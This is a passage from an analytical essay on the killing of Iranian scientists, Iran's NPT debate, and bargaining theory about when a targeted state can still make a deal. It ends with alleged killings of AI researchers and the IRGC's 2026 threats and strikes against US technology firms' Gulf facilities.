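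This reading of Israel's aims gave Iran's leaders a reason to be patient. The government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, promised to punish the aggressor, "but not on the playing field that he defines", and warned against linking the assassination to nuclear negotiations. Some Israelis thought the suspicion reasonable. Yadlin and Orion (2020), in *The Assassination of Fakhrizadeh*, inferred that whoever ordered the killing wanted to obstruct Biden's diplomacy as well as damage the nuclear programme.

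At the funeral, however, a statement read out in Khamenei's name rejected the hope behind Rouhani's patience. It said that some people believed dialogue could end the hostility, but "this is not possible, because our enemies oppose the nature of the Islamic Republic". This comes very close to claiming that bargaining is pointless. Protesters outside Rouhani's house demanded "only war", and a hardline newspaper called for a strike on the Israeli port of Haifa that would cause heavy casualties.

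The two readings contradict each other, because there is no reason to spoil talks that cannot end the conflict. The dispute also affected policy, as parliament rushed through its enrichment law over Rouhani's objections. The two camps disagreed less about retaliation. Amir Toumaj, an independent Iran researcher, found that officials and the media differed mainly over whether to strike back at once or wait until the danger of a trap had passed (JISS's *Experts say Iran likely to delay retaliation against Israel*).

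Khamenei acted more like Rouhani than like the protesters. Iran did not start a war, and it joined the Vienna talks the following April. In remarks quoted by Crisis Group, Khamenei said the enemy focused on the nuclear issue to prevent Iran's scientific progress. He then said that "Diplomacy is also good" and that Iran's negotiators were working to have sanctions lifted. He seems to have thought that Iran could still negotiate over the sanctions even though the hostility was permanent.

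Iran had sent similarly mixed messages in January 2012. In the week of Ahmadi Roshan's death, the editor of the hardline newspaper Kayhan asked why Iran did not assassinate Israeli officials in return, while Larijani, then speaker of parliament, said in Turkey that Iran was ready for nuclear talks with the world powers. He said the talks could succeed "if they are serious and not a game", according to Naharnet's *Khamenei*.

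### Regime change and informants

After the June 2025 war, Khamenei said that Israel had wanted to overthrow the government. He argued that it had attacked "certain figures and sensitive centers" to weaken the system and bring people into the streets (The Times of Israel, *Khamenei says Israel launched war to 'overthrow system' in Iran*, 2025). An aide to Iran's president also said the aim was regime change (Iran International, *US-Israeli attacks aimed at Iran regime change, presidential aide says*).

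This is the best supported of the Iranian readings, because Netanyahu had called on Iranians to rise up. But it makes the scientists' work almost irrelevant, since it implies that Israel killed physicists for the same reason as generals, to make the state look weak. Two weeks later, Khamenei again told mourners that the enemy was after their knowledge. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different precautions. A government would protect laboratories and train replacements if it feared for its science, but it would watch the streets for unrest if it feared an uprising.

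Iran's leaders also look for traitors. Khamenei said that the plan had relied on "dormant cells of mercenaries", who he said included monarchists and hooligans (All Israel News). He was speaking to judiciary officials, who would try anyone accused of belonging to such a cell.

Infiltration had been a worry in 2020 too. In *The Assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh*, Khoshnood (2020) called the killing a major breach of Iranian counterintelligence and a possible sign that the security services were compromised. Ali Shamkhani, then head of the Supreme National Security Council, blamed the Mossad and the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group. He said the attackers had used electronic devices and had not been at the site. He offered no evidence at the time, but later reporting supported his claim that the attack was carried out remotely. The claim was also convenient for him because it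 gave the guards an excuse for not catching the attackers.

Officials who treat informants as the urgent problem need to know how the attackers learned a scientist's route, regardless of whether Israel wants to delay a bomb or topple the government. They respond with arrests and secrecy, which can hurt diplomacy even if officials have reached no conclusion about Israeli aims, because a state hunting for spies is unlikely to welcome inspectors who want to interview its scientists.

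### What Israel said it wanted

Israel said little about its aims during the covert campaign. Its military chief, Benny Gantz, predicted just before Ahmadi Roshan's death that things would happen to Iran in 2012 "in an unnatural way", and a military spokesman wrote afterwards that he was not shedding a tear. Anonymous officials described a campaign to delay the programme and frighten scientists away from it.

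In June 2025 Israel went from secretly delaying Iran's nuclear programme to openly destroying it. Netanyahu announced an operation "to roll back the Iranian threat to Israel's very survival". A day later he boasted of killing the "senior technologists" he said were leading a race to build atomic weapons. The Israeli commander who spoke to Frontline said the planners chose targets they thought critical "to deny Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons".

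Israel's attitude to Iran's government also changed. During the 2025 war, Netanyahu told Fox News that regime change "certainly could" result from the strikes (Republica). In 2026, Israel devoted much of its firepower to the government's centres of repression. Warren Strobel, a Washington Post intelligence reporter, told Frontline that the Israelis "really want regime change", but that it was less clear whether the United States did.

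Israel did not say in any of these statements that it opposed Iranian science. But its account of the nuclear threat barely distinguished between having a weapon and being able to build one. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, told Frontline in 2026 that Iran had the uranium, the technology and the missiles, and that "the last thing they had to do is to assemble it together". If having the technology is most of the threat, an Iranian official can easily conclude that Israel objects to the technology. Khamenei's phrase "your religion and knowledge" exaggerates what Israel said about weapons expertise, but Israel's statements did show a concern with knowledge.

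### Why the speeches are weak evidence

Khamenei was making a similar case before the killings of 2010 to 2012. In June 2008, at the shrine of his predecessor Ruhollah Khomeini, he tied the nuclear programme to the goals of the revolution and spoke of the nation's enemies and its progress (Los Angeles Times, *IRAN*, 2008). Only Hosseinpour's disputed death in 2007 came before the speech. The later killings may have made Khamenei more certain of the doctrine, but he cannot have learned it from them.

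The doctrine was also useful at home. In February 2012 Khamenei was speaking to people who might be killed next, and he needed them to keep coming to work. He told them that the enemy's anger would show Iranians "that they have chosen the right path". By this reasoning, no attack could justify changing course. Officials had a similar motive for insisting that the killings achieved nothing, because an attacker who believed them would have less reason to kill again.

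The killings may have had more influence on Iranians who did not already share Khamenei's view. Responsible Statecraft reported in 2020 that it had become common to hear that "The mullahs are right about Israel and the U.S.", though the article cited no polling. If opinion did move that way, many Iranians still opposed their rulers, who killed thousands of protesters in the crackdown before the 2026 war.

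Saeed Ghasseminejad, an adviser at FDD, argued instead that Khamenei took the 2025 ceasefire as a sign of American weakness and of his own government's security. FDD favours harsh pressure on Iran, so this interpretation suits its case. But Araghchi made a comparable argument in November 2026, when he said that the enemy had gone from demanding unconditional surrender to seeking an unconditional ceasefire and then unconditional negotiations (Press TV's *Iran FM* (2026)). Leaders who think this way may believe that their enemies would destroy them if they could, and still expect those enemies to settle once the war does them enough harm. They would see an enemy's unlimited aims as a reason to hold out for better terms rather than to give up on a deal.

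### The debate about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Iran's decision about whether to stay in the NPT would be better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than a speech, because leaving would alarm Iran's friends and could invite another attack. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If Iran's leaders were convinced that the attacks would continue whatever they did, they would have much less reason to stay.

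In the autumn of 2026, Iranian politicians argued openly about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, saying that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, replied that Iran would not leave, on the instructions of higher officials. But he thought Iran should withdraw once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal before then could be damaging. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian report, covers both men.

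The calls then spread beyond parliament. Former foreign minister Manouchehr Mottaki wanted Iran to re-examine its membership of the treaty (Libnanews' *Iran : la doctrine nucléaire reste en débat* (2026)). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for Iran to consider withdrawal and said a revision of its defence doctrine was inevitable (Press TV's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts* (2026)). Three days later Qashqavi, a senior member of parliament, called withdrawal a "serious national demand" and questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on nuclear facilities (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). He and Haji Deligani were complaining about the bombing of the country as a whole, including the scientists' deaths.

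The officials in charge of security policy were more cautious. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran still avoided building weapons but might leave the treaty (Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear doctrine not changed, but NPT withdrawal possible* (2026)). By November he was saying that Iran could withdraw if hostilities resumed (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)). He also responded to reports that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, might revoke his father's religious ban on nuclear weapons, saying that no new decision had been made (Prensa Latina's *Iran rules out new decisions to change nuclear doctrine* (2026)). In the same remarks he acknowledged a letter from the American vice president, which The Wall Street Journal described as an attempt to restart peace talks.

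Rezaei attached a condition to his threat, which makes sense only if he thought Iran's enemies could choose not to attack and were not going to attack regardless of what Iran did. The threat has the same form as those Schelling described, with Iran making it.

Other explanations for Iran's restraint are less reassuring. Ardestani advised staying in the treaty until Iran had a weapon, and a government following that advice would look much the same from outside as one that hoped for a deal. Iran also had to consider its allies. Araghchi said on 21 November that the doctrine had not changed, that the question had "supporters and opponents", and that Russia and China opposed a change (Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026)).

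Two weeks later, at a conference in Doha, Araghchi hinted that the doctrine might change after all, according to Ghanem (2026), *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*. On the same day he called the June memorandum a basis for negotiations. He may have been trying to raise the price of a deal, or preparing other governments for a decision to build a bomb. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal without saying what would make it reconsider, that would be much stronger evidence than any of Khamenei's speeches that its leaders no longer believed a bargain was possible.

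## When a state whose scientists are being killed can still make a deal

Iran's leaders said that their enemies would always be hostile, yet they kept negotiating. These positions are compatible, because if betrayal is unlikely enough and refusing would do enough harm, a government can sensibly sign an agreement that its enemy might break. Killing a scientist makes betrayal look more likely, but whether that rules out a deal depends on how much risk of betrayal the government would accept.

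### Why states turn down terms they would like

Estimates of how often American threats have worked range from 18 to 31 percent. Pauly thinks weak assurances help explain the low rate. He calls the tension between threats and promises of restraint the assurance dilemma. If the United States moves bombers within range of Iran, an attack becomes easier to imagine, even after Iran has complied.

Attacks may also continue after a concession even when the attacker wants to stop. The attacker may have other demands and keep punishing the target for not meeting them, its allies may keep attacking after it has stopped, or the concession may reveal something that makes it more suspicious. Iran has reason to worry about each of these. It could close a weapons project and still be attacked over its missiles, or satisfy Washington while Israel went on killing its scientists. If it gave inspectors a full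 list of its weapons scientists, the list could be used to choose targets for the next attack.

The 2015 nuclear deal avoided the problem of confession because American negotiators did not press Iran to admit past weapons work. Secretary of State John Kerry said in June 2015, "We know what they did." Pauly argues that this made it safer for Iran to concede, since a concession would reveal little its enemies did not already know.

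Offers of talks can also be a trick. Pauly's example is Japan in 1941, whose diplomats kept negotiating with the United States after their government had decided on war. Iran has a more recent example from June 2025, when the United States and Israel faked a rift.

A commitment problem can prevent a deal even when nobody is lying. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which he illustrates with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to.

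Fearon explains preventive war in the same way. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more later, so its rival may attack while it still has the advantage. The rival may want to avoid a worse peace later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Israel could therefore want to stop an Iranian bomb even if it never expected Iran to use one. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. Going from no bomb to one within months would be an extreme case of such a shift.

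Iran has a commitment problem of its own, because some concessions would leave it weaker. Pauly's example is Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. If Iran shipped out its enriched uranium, it would lose its quickest route to a deterrent, and its enemies might then demand more. Pauly distinguishes this fear about the future from the more immediate fear that the current attacks will continue whatever Iran does. Killing scientists mostly adds to the immediate fear.

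### How much doubt a deal can survive

A simple calculation shows how these fears affect the decision. Suppose a government has to accept or refuse a deal, and let

- p be the chance that the attacks continue after it complies,
- B be the value of a deal that the attacker keeps,
- C be the cost of complying and coming under attack anyway, and
- R be the value of refusing, which is negative if refusal brings more bombing or sanctions.

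Complying is worth B with probability 1 − p and −C with probability p. The government should therefore accept if

(1 − p)B − pC ≥ R,

which rearranges to

p ≤ (B − R) / (B + C).

If B = 10, C = 20 and R = −5, the limit is 15/30, or 0.5, so the government should accept unless the attacks are more likely than not to continue. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured such values for Iran. But the formula shows that a government can have good reason to accept a deal while far from certain that the attacks will stop. Pauly makes the same point when he describes every concession as partly a bet.

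An attacker can raise the limit by making refusal worse. If R falls to −11, the limit rises to 0.7. A more generous offer also raises it, from 0.5 to about 0.63 if B doubles to 20. A demand that leaves the target defenceless lowers the limit, to about 0.38 if C rises to 30.

Iran faced a very bad R in 2003. American forces had just conquered Iraq, and Washington was offering Iran no assurance. When someone asked a senior American official what Iran should learn from the war, he replied, "Take a number." Iran halted the Amad Plan anyway. Pauly concedes that his theory cannot explain this decision and that fear of the United States can. But Iran kept some of the research going in secret, which reduced what it stood to lose if the Americans attacked anyway.

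Harsher sanctions did not win concessions from Iran after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018. Iran had made its concessions of 2013 to 2015 when its oil exports had fallen to just over a million barrels a day. Under the renewed sanctions, exports fell below half a million barrels a day in 2020, yet Iran expanded its nuclear work. Pauly attributes this to the loss of assurance. In terms of the formula, refusing had become more painful, but the United States had just abandoned a deal that Iran was keeping, so Iran's estimate of p must have risen. Iran may also have been waiting for the American election of 2020. If so, refusing would have seemed less painful to Iran than one would infer from the export figures.

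The formula somewhat understates the case for accepting a deal, because it uses the same R whatever kind of attacker the government faces. An attacker that would break a deal would probably also hurt a government that refused one. Suppose refusing is worth −5 against an attacker that would keep the deal and −15 against one that would not. If complying leaves the government 15 better off than refusing when the attacker keeps the deal and 5 worse off when it does not, the government should accept as long as p is no higher than 0.75. A government that expects an attack either way loses little by complying, unless the concession makes the country easier to attack.

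### What a killing adds

Let p be the chance that the attacker's aims are unlimited. Assume for the moment that an attacker with limited aims always stops when the government complies, and that one with unlimited aims never stops. Before the attacker kills a scientist, the government puts p at 0.3 and believes that attackers with unlimited aims kill scientists 80 percent of the time.

How far p should rise depends on how often attackers with limited aims do the same. If they do so 40 percent of the time, Bayes's rule gives

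p = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46.

This is below the limit of 0.5, so the government should still accept a deal. If attackers with limited aims kill scientists only 10 percent of the time, then

p = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.77,

and the deal fails. It would fail even at the more forgiving limit of 0.75. With these starting figures and a limit of 0.5, the break-even rate is about 34 percent.

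The claim that killing scientists reveals unlimited aims therefore assumes that states with limited aims rarely do it. Nobody knows how often they do. Jordan and Whitlark's list of attacks is not enough to calculate the rate, which would also require a list of states that could have attacked scientists but chose not to, and an independent way of knowing each state's aims.

The rate probably differs a lot between kinds of attack. A state that only wants to delay a nuclear weapon may well try a deniable killing but is less likely to bomb an engineering school, so a school bombing should raise p more than a deniable killing.

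A campaign of killings is harder to interpret than a single killing. If the government treated two killings as independent evidence, each twice as likely from an attacker with unlimited aims as from one with limited aims, p would rise from 0.3 to 0.63 and the deal would fail. But the four killings of 2010 to 2012 probably followed from one Israeli decision to run a campaign, so they were not independent signals. If attackers with limited aims are also twice as likely to pause as those with unlimited aims, a pause after one killing would bring p back down from 0.46 to 0.3.

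Given the problems Pauly describes, it is too generous to assume that an attacker with limited aims always stops. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such an attacker continues, perhaps because it cannot control an ally. The total chance of continued attacks rises from 0.46 to just above 0.5, and the deal fails when it would otherwise have survived the killing. For a government already close to rejecting a deal, a small doubt about whether Washington can restrain Israel may matter as much as a large doubt about Israel's aims.

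Powell describes a case in which learning about an enemy did end the search for a deal. Britain was unsure of Hitler's ambitions in the 1930s and helped make ever larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it would be unwilling to meet his demands. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." The occupation was informative because a Germany that only wanted to unite German speakers would have had little reason to take Prague. Killing a weapons scientist is much weaker evidence, since a state that only wants to prevent a bomb has an obvious reason to do it.

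### The cases compared

The table sets out the main cases and separates what the attackers offered the scientists from what anyone offered the government.

| Case | Scale | Claimed or denied | Exit offered | State of talks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1944 | One target, unharmed | Secret | None to Heisenberg or to Germany, short of surrender | None | Plan dropped; Germany defeated |
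| Egypt, from 1962 | One man missing, two parcel bombs, one attempted killing | Covert | Engineers could go home; nothing for Egypt | Israel lobbied West Germany | Senior Germans left, mostly after pay and politics changed |
| Iraq, 1979–81 | One scientist dead; bombs and threats against suppliers | Covert; an obscure group claimed one bombing | Suppliers could stop selling; nothing for Iraq | United States pressed Italy | Israel bombed the reactor |
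| Iran, 2010–12 | Four dead, one wounded | Israel neither confirmed nor denied | Scientists could leave, though nobody spelled this out; sanctions relief for Iran | Secret contacts | Interim accord in 2013, full deal in 2015 |
| Iran, 2020 | One dead | Israel did not claim it | None known for Fakhrizadeh; return to the 2015 deal for Iran | About to resume | Six rounds in Vienna by June 2021, eventually no deal |
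| Iran, June 2025 | At least 14 dead | Israel claimed it at once | Israel told scientists to avoid weapons work; American offer to Iran | Under way until the attack | Ceasefire, but no deal |
| Iran, 2026 | Unclear, probably fewer than ten dead | Israel announced several deaths | Little for scientists; American peace plan for Iran | Interrupted, then resumed during the bombing | June memorandum, which soon collapsed |

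The German, Egyptian and Iraqi cases cannot show that killing scientists prevents a deal, because nobody was offering those governments one. In each of the four Iranian cases, the United States was offering terms or was about to. Two of the four ended in a signed agreement, and neither the number of deaths nor Israel's openness about them predicts which two. Iran signed in 2013 after four deniable killings and in 2026 after a war in which Israel announced its victims, but no deal followed the single killing of 2020.

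Both agreements came during a pause. The interim accord came 22 months after the last killing of the earlier campaign, and the memorandum came about two months after the April ceasefire. This timing is what we would expect if a pause reassures the target. But governments close to a deal also have a reason to stop killing, so progress in the talks may have led to the pause as well as resulted from it. Seven cases, most of them complicated by wars or sanctions, are not enough to separate the two effects.

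Pauly gives the fullest account of how Washington made its promises believable before the 2015 deal. The Obama administration refused Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed for an effective strike on Iran's deepest sites, while improving its own ability to carry one out. It also sent senior officials to Israel so often that an attack would have embarrassed or endangered them. Gary Samore, an adviser to Obama, recalled that at one point a new official was arriving every week. By mid-2012 the Israeli debate about a strike had subsided, and Pauly points out that Iran came to negotiate only afterwards. If threats alone had persuaded Iran, it would probably have come when an Israeli attack was most likely.

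But the timing also fits the sanctions. In March 2012, Europe cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the main international payment messaging system, and its oil embargo began the same year. The restraint coincided with the economic pain, and each probably made the other more effective.

In the Vienna talks, Iran wanted a guarantee that a senior American official called "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make." Reuters reported that Iran was still asking for guarantees in November 2026, when Foreign Minister Araghchi said it had discussed possible confidence-building measures with mediators.

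### Can a state bargain over what its scientists know?

The claim that killing scientists signals unlimited aims depends partly on the idea that a state cannot surrender knowledge. But a government can agree to limit what its physicists do with their knowledge, much as states limit other sources of power. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give up some sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as examples of states limiting their own future power. Several programmes have tried to limit how weapons scientists use their knowledge by paying them to do other work.

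**The former Soviet Union.** The largest attempt followed the Soviet collapse in 1991, when scientists' pay plummeted and Western governments feared, with some reason, that some would sell their skills abroad. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the memoir of Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute. He wrote that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in Moscow that year, was meant for people like him, and a similar centre operated in Ukraine. In 1994 the US Department of Energy added a programme that supplemented scientists' salaries, often through the two centres, and tried to create lasting private jobs for them.

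Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, used a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to test whether Western aid worked. About 20 percent said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference. This is encouraging, but survey answers are a weak guide to what people would do, and the scientists who won Western grants may already have been less inclined to go.

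American auditors were much less impressed with the Energy Department's programme. The department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists and helped create 2,790 long-term jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's investigative agency, examined projects involving about 6,450 of the scientists and found that more than half had never claimed any weapons experience. The
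 scientists included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department also relied on companies and institutes to report the jobs in good faith. At one Russian institute, where it had counted 350 new jobs, officials said only 160 people had worked, most of them part-time.

Nobody can say how many weapons scientists the payments kept at home. Officials at 14 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO visited said their staff were now paid regularly and were unlikely to leave for countries of concern, but Russia's economic recovery may explain much of this. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, said the Moscow centre could not by itself stop determined espionage, and that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do a lot of damage. Russia eventually lost interest in the centre, and WMD Junction's *The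 Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* reported that, nearly twenty years after its founding, Moscow had been signalling for more than a year that it meant to withdraw.

The Soviet example is also less relevant to Iran than it looks. Western governments feared that Russian scientists would help other countries, while Israel fears that Iran's scientists will work for Iran. Western governments were also not asking Russia to give up its own nuclear weapons.

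The closest precedent for a deal with Iran is Muammar Qaddafi's 2003 agreement with the United States and Britain to abandon Libya's nuclear programme. American officials later estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists knew enough about weapons of mass destruction to be a risk. Libya said it would keep paying them, so the Americans concentrated on converting the places where they worked. They helped scientists at Tajura, formerly Libya's nuclear research centre, move into desalination and water chemistry. By May 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $934,000 on five projects, but 97 percent of this went to its own laboratories in the United States. Only about $24,000 reached Libya, or about $120 for each of the 200 scientists.

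So little money probably didn't change much, although Libya was paying the salaries itself. More importantly, neither the United States nor Britain demanded that the 200 scientists disappear. They accepted a deal that left the knowledge in Libya and moved the people who had it into other work.

According to Pauly, Qaddafi constantly suspected during the negotiations that his opponents would disarm him and then attack. Washington and London worked hard to reassure him, in part by showing him privately how much they already knew. The deal handled Libya's scientists successfully, but it did not protect Qaddafi's government, which American and British air power helped to topple eight years later.

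**Iraq.** The American programme in Iraq began in 2004, after the invasion. By May 2007 the Energy Department had approved 29 projects and spent about $2.7 million. The scientists studied radon exposure, radioactive material in Baghdad's watershed and salt-tolerant wheat. The projects were short because of the violence, and laboratory officials acknowledged that most had no commercial prospects. They may have kept some scientists usefully busy, but they don't show that a state can bargain over its scientists' knowledge, because the United States had already overthrown the government that employed them.

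A similar arrangement would be harder in Iran, because someone would have to identify the weapons scientists, which Iran has good reason to avoid. The arrangement would also be difficult to verify. In Russia and Ukraine, the Energy Department paid thousands of people who had never claimed to have worked on weapons, even though the institutes were cooperating. Iran planned after 2003 to disguise some weapons research as ordinary university work, so giving a physicist a civilian post would not reassure Israel unless inspectors could see what he did there.

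A physicist re-employed in desalination for five years can go back to weapons work if the attacks resume, so Iran would lose less by complying with an enemy that turned out to be dishonest. If that reduced C from 20 to 12 in the earlier example, the limit on p would rise from 0.5 to 0.68. The drawback for Israel is that it would have to trust Iran not to send him back.

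## AI specialists and AI company staff as targets since 2025

Iranian state media accuse Israel of killing three AI researchers since June 2025, although public evidence does not show that Israel chose any of them for his work on AI. In 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the Gulf and said they had attacked two of them. In San Francisco, a man with no known link to any government allegedly firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive.

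### Two deaths in June 2025

Majid Tajan Jari, a 35-year-old AI specialist, died after the opening strikes of the June 2025 war. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes an Iranian report that a building across from his home exploded and that he died in hospital. The Institute does not know whether Israel targeted him and knows of no role he had in weapons work. *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (Ramazani, 2026), an article for the state broadcaster Press TV, reports that he taught children to program and wrote his doctoral thesis on a robot that spoke Persian and English. He was also testing image-recognition tools for industry, including facial recognition. Such tools can have military uses, but nothing in his career would give a planner worried about a nuclear bomb a reason to target him.

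The other man's identity is uncertain. Media reports named a scientist called Mahdi Zakerian Amiri among the dead, but the Institute searched for him and found a specialist in international relations. An Iranian government letter protesting the killings lists a 33-year-old engineer, Mohammadreza Zakarian Amiri, as a "leading AI specialist". Ramazani gives a similar name and says that this man died with his wife and two daughters, aged five years and seven months. Journalists may have confused two people. The government letter and the state broadcaster both report that an AI researcher died, but they are not independent of each other. The only hint of a military connection is the engineer's master's degree from the defence ministry's Malek Ashtar University.

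Ramazani also writes that a single bombing of a residential building killed both men. This fits the hospital report only if Zakarian lived in the building that exploded and Tajan Jari lived opposite. In that case Tajan Jari was probably a bystander.

Neither man is among the eleven scientists Israel named and gave reasons for killing. If Israel had wanted to frighten Iran's AI researchers, it would have had a reason to name these two. Academics also tend to live near each other, as they did in Tehranchi's block, so attacking weapons scientists in their homes was likely to kill researchers from other fields, even if Israel had no interest in their work.

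### The death of Ali Ehsanian in Nice

Ali Ehsanian died in Nice in the spring of 2026, during or just after the heaviest fighting of that year's war. His doctoral subject was machine learning for 6G wireless networks, according to *EHSANIAN Ali*, a page from EURECOM, the French institute where he studied. That makes him a communications engineer who used AI, a narrower description than the "AI pioneer" of the headlines.

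On 15 June Ramazani wrote that "all evidence points to" the Mossad, but conceded later in the article that "definitive public evidence remains limited". He gives four reasons for suspicion:

1. Ehsanian died during a war in which Israel was assassinating people.
2. His research could help to coordinate drones or military radios.
3. He had worked with Iran's defence ministry during his military service from 2018 to 2020.
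4. In earlier cases, Iranian officials had first called a death suspicious and later blamed a foreign service.

None of these reasons is evidence of how he died. The first three would apply to many Iranian engineers, and the fourth relies on an official suspicion as evidence that the suspicion is correct.

Even the date of death is unclear. Most reports give 28 March, but *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) notes that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, put it in mid-April. Press TV gives 28 March and says the body returned to Iran "nearly six weeks" later, on 11 June, but those dates are almost eleven weeks apart. Baghaei linked the case to two other murders of Iranians in France and spoke of both racism and terrorism. If the motive was racism, the killing would not be evidence of Israel's aims.

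By late June, French authorities had not announced a finding of murder, and prosecutors had announced no charges or suspects. Bar (2026), in *Iranian AI pioneer killed, Tehran blames Mossad*, reports that French police called the case unsolved and did not rule out murder, but also that they had made no public statement naming Ehsanian. It is therefore unclear where the police comments on the case came from. Israel may have killed him, since it has killed Iranian scientists before, but so far the accusation rests on who he was and when he died.

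Ramazani nevertheless argues in Press TV that attacks first on nuclear scientists and then on AI researchers reveal an enemy whose objective extends to Iranian science as a whole. Here the inference to permanent denial depends on three deaths: one of a probable bystander, one of a man whose identity is disputed and one that is unexplained. The article's list of earlier assassinations begins with Ardeshir Hosseinpour's disputed death in 2007. Once a doubtful case is on such a list, later writers can cite it as part of a pattern, which makes the next doubtful case look like murder.

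### The threat to 18 companies

On 31 March 2026 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named 18 companies as military targets. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) gives the full list, which includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Palantir. Sixteen were American, and not all of those were technology firms. The other two were G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and a cybersecurity provider in Dubai.

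The Guards accused American technology and AI companies of being the main element in "designing and tracking" assassination targets. Quartz quotes the threat as "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed", starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. *IRGC Threatens 18 US Firms as Middle East Conflict Deepens*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives a narrower version, in which the Guards threatened to destroy the companies' "relevant units". The Guards told employees to leave their workplaces at once to save their lives, and people living within a kilometre of the companies' facilities in the region to evacuate.

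The accusation had some basis. The United States had reportedly used Anthropic's AI in its opening air strikes, and Israel was using a new AI platform to help track Iranian officials, according to Engadget's *Iran threatens imminent attacks on US tech companies in the Middle East*. But the list included JPMorgan and Tesla and omitted Anthropic, so the Guards may have chosen companies more for having property within range than for helping to find targets.

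President Trump replied that Iran didn't "have much left to threaten", according to a Reuters report carried by The Nation (Thailand), *IRGC threatens US firms in the Middle East* (2026). Intel still announced steps to protect its staff and facilities in the region, and Quartz reports that some American firms had already asked employees in the Gulf to work remotely.

Attacks followed within two days. On 1 April missiles hit the Bahrain headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that hosts equipment for Amazon's cloud business, and started fires, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*. On 2 April the Guards said they had struck Amazon in Bahrain and Oracle in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Ziyauddin's *Iran Attacks Oracle Data Center In Dubai After Amazon Strike In Bahrain*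 (2026) noted that nobody had verified the claims. The evidence is therefore better for the Bahrain attack than for the Dubai one, and the Guards' claim to have "destroyed" the Amazon site remains unverified.

### What kind of threat it was

The Guards' statement resembles the coercive threats that Schelling described. The Guards named the behaviour that had to stop, threatened a penalty for each repetition and gave a deadline. They declared facilities as their targets and gave the people inside a chance to leave. An attacker that wanted to deprive America of AI skills would have no reason to warn the engineers. Iran's stated aim was limited, because it objected to how its enemies used AI, not to their having it.

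The employees, however, could not meet the demand. An engineer at a Gulf data centre can leave the building, but only the American and Israeli governments could stop an Israeli assassination. In Egypt, by contrast, it was the German engineers who could comply, not Nasser.

Iran also undermined the promise implied by its threat. Iranian drones had hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in early March, weeks before the Guards set any terms. The April attack hit Amazon again, although The New Arab's *Iran just threatened to attack US companies* (2026) points out that Amazon was not on the list. A company could reasonably conclude that staying off the list would not protect it. The Guards' justification was also ambiguous. Retaliating for every assassination is coercion, but the Guards also said they were "disabling the terror machine". That is brute force in Schelling's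 sense, and it would give them a reason to keep attacking even if the assassinations stopped.

Iran's stated conditions then changed. On 21 July the Guards said they had attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain again, this time in response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). In October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, threatened to target US tech assets after any new attack on Iran, in an interview reported in Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). He repeated the threat to CNN in late November and promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026).

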